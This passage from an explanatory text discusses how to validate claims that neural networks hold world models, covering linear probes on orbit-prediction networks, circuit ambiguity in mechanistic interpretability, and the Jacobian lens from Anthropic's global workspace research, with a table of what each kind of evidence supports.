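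Liu and colleagues trained new networks on continuous coordinates and varied how many past positions each could use. With 100 positions, the activations encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). With two positions, R² rose to about 0.999 for the force and fell to about 0.9 for the ellipse. Liu and colleagues call the 100-position network Keplerian and the two-position network Newtonian. The Keplerian network made better long-range predictions.

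The result for two positions is less surprising than it sounds. If r₁, r₂ and r₃ are successive positions a short time Δt apart, the planet's acceleration is approximately

(r₃ − 2r₂ + r₁) / Δt²

A network that predicts r₃ accurately from r₁ and r₂ alone has in effect computed the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A linear probe could read the components of the force from any activity that encodes all three positions. Liu and colleagues also relied on linear probes and didn't test whether the networks use the force or can apply it to a new task. Their study plausibly explains why the original network failed, but it isn't yet evidence that the new one would pass the original test.

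### Features, circuits and rival explanations

Probes test for a property the researcher has already chosen. In *mechanistic interpretability*, researchers try to work out more generally how a network produces its outputs, by dividing it into parts they can understand. A *feature* is a pattern of activity that represents one property. A *circuit* is a group of components that work together to compute something.

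Some of these explanations are quite convincing. Nanda and colleagues traced how the Othello network detects empty squares. The attention part of its first layer copies information about which squares the players have used, and a probe for empty squares is 76.8% accurate before that step and 98.9% accurate after it. Beckmann and colleagues found a "goal compass" in the taxi network that encodes the direction to the destination. When they removed it, the network still produced legal turns but had great trouble reaching distant destinations.

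The methods have also failed in several ways:

- A feature can be good for reading and poor for steering. A linear probe identified the taxi's intersection with 98.1% accuracy, but edits based on the probe's directions moved the taxi successfully at most 59% of the time, against 93% for edits based on average activity at each intersection.
- An explanation may cover only part of the behaviour, like the Othello board late in the game.
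- Sparse autoencoders often fail on unfamiliar data.
- The parts may not add up to a coherent whole. The orbit paper cites research that found "bags of heuristics" in an Othello network, meaning many separate rules of thumb.

Several explanations may fit the same network. Suppose a network contains two identical components, and either one alone reproduces the network's behaviour perfectly. An analyst who removes one and sees no change may conclude that the other is the circuit, so two analysts may reach opposite conclusions if they start with different components.

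The meaning of a circuit can be ambiguous too. Suppose a component's output is high only when both of its inputs are high. If "high" stands for "true", the component computes "and". If "low" stands for "true", it computes "or", because the output is true whenever at least one input is true.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, checked how common such ambiguity is. They trained networks on simple logical functions and used networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. In every case, more than one explanation fit. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several possible interpretations. Interventions didn't resolve the ambiguity, because several algorithms passed the causal tests, and one algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

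These were toy networks, and nobody can list every explanation of a large one. A large network has more behaviour to test explanations against, but also many more possible explanations, so there is no obvious reason to expect the ambiguity to disappear. A validator can rely on either of two explanations if both predict the same outputs for every input and every change that matters to the user. The ambiguity matters if one explanation uses an applicant's branch, the other doesn't, and the developer plans to remove the branch based on one of them.

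### What a language model is ready to put into words

Othello and Manhattan have known rules, so researchers can compare a network's activity with the truth. They have no such reference for a general-purpose language model. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, July 2026) starts from the words that a model is likely to produce.

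*Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (Bownds, 2026) describes a tool called the *Jacobian lens*, which finds the concepts that a model's internal activity is "poised to verbalize". A Jacobian is a table of slopes, like the gradient used in training, but its slopes measure how a small change in each activation affects each output. The lens averages these effects over many contexts. If increasing some activity generally makes "Paris" more likely later in the text, the lens links that activity to "Paris", even if the model hasn't written the word.

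Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns found this way form something like a *global workspace*. In neuroscience, a global workspace is a proposed system that makes a small part of the brain's activity available for report and deliberate reasoning while most processing stays automatic. The claim is about how information moves through the model. A model that wrongly treats Sydney as the capital of Australia could have "Sydney" in its workspace, so the lens may show what the model is about to use without showing that the model represents the world correctly.

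The lens has an advantage over an ordinary probe because it measures effects on the output. But an average effect may not hold in a particular conversation, and the effects of small changes may not predict those of large ones. To check a particular case, a validator would still have to change the model's internal activity and see whether the answer changes.

The outside assessment isn't fully independent. Anthropic's *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says the company invited experts to comment. Two of them, Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, helped develop the theory of the brain that inspired much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), they disclose several rounds of exchange with one of the researchers, during which the report changed partly in response to their questions. That probably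 improved the report, but it makes them more like reviewers than a team repeating the experiments. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on an open model and finds no proof for or against subjective experience in Claude. This shows that others can use the tool, but it is far from confirming the main claims.

### What a validator may claim

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports.

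| Evidence | What a validator may claim | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate predictions on new cases | The model predicts well on cases like these | How it does so |
| A probe that does much better on the trained network than on an untrained one | The activity contains information about the property | Whether the model uses it |
| A probe that fails | This kind of probe didn't find the property in this form | Whether the property is there in another form |
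| An intervention that changes outputs as expected, when random changes of the same size don't | The model uses this representation on inputs like those tested | Whether it does so reliably elsewhere |
| Compression, distinction and detour tests | How consistently the outputs fit one set of rules | Which part of the model causes the failures |
| Retraining on a small new task | Whether the model readily builds on the known structure | Whether it holds that structure without reusing it |
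| A feature or circuit | This explanation accounts for the behaviour tested | Whether a different explanation fits equally well |
| The Jacobian lens | This activity tends to make certain words more likely | Whether it does so in a given case, and whether the content is true |

A validation report should make specific claims that other people can check by repeating the tests. For example, it could say that a model tracks which intersection a taxi has reached, that changing this information in the model changes its turns, and that the model gives valid directions on a stated share of journeys with detours. The claim "the model has a world model" is too vague to check this way.

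Customers who use a model over the internet rarely have access to its activations, which probes, interventions and the lens require, but they can run consistency tests, which need only the outputs. The lender could write 100 pairs of conversations for its customer assistant. Both conversations in a pair would give the same facts about a borrower in a different order and end with the same question. If each question has one correct answer and the assistant contradicts itself on 20 pairs, at least 20 of its 200 answers are wrong, even if the lender doesn't yet know which ones.
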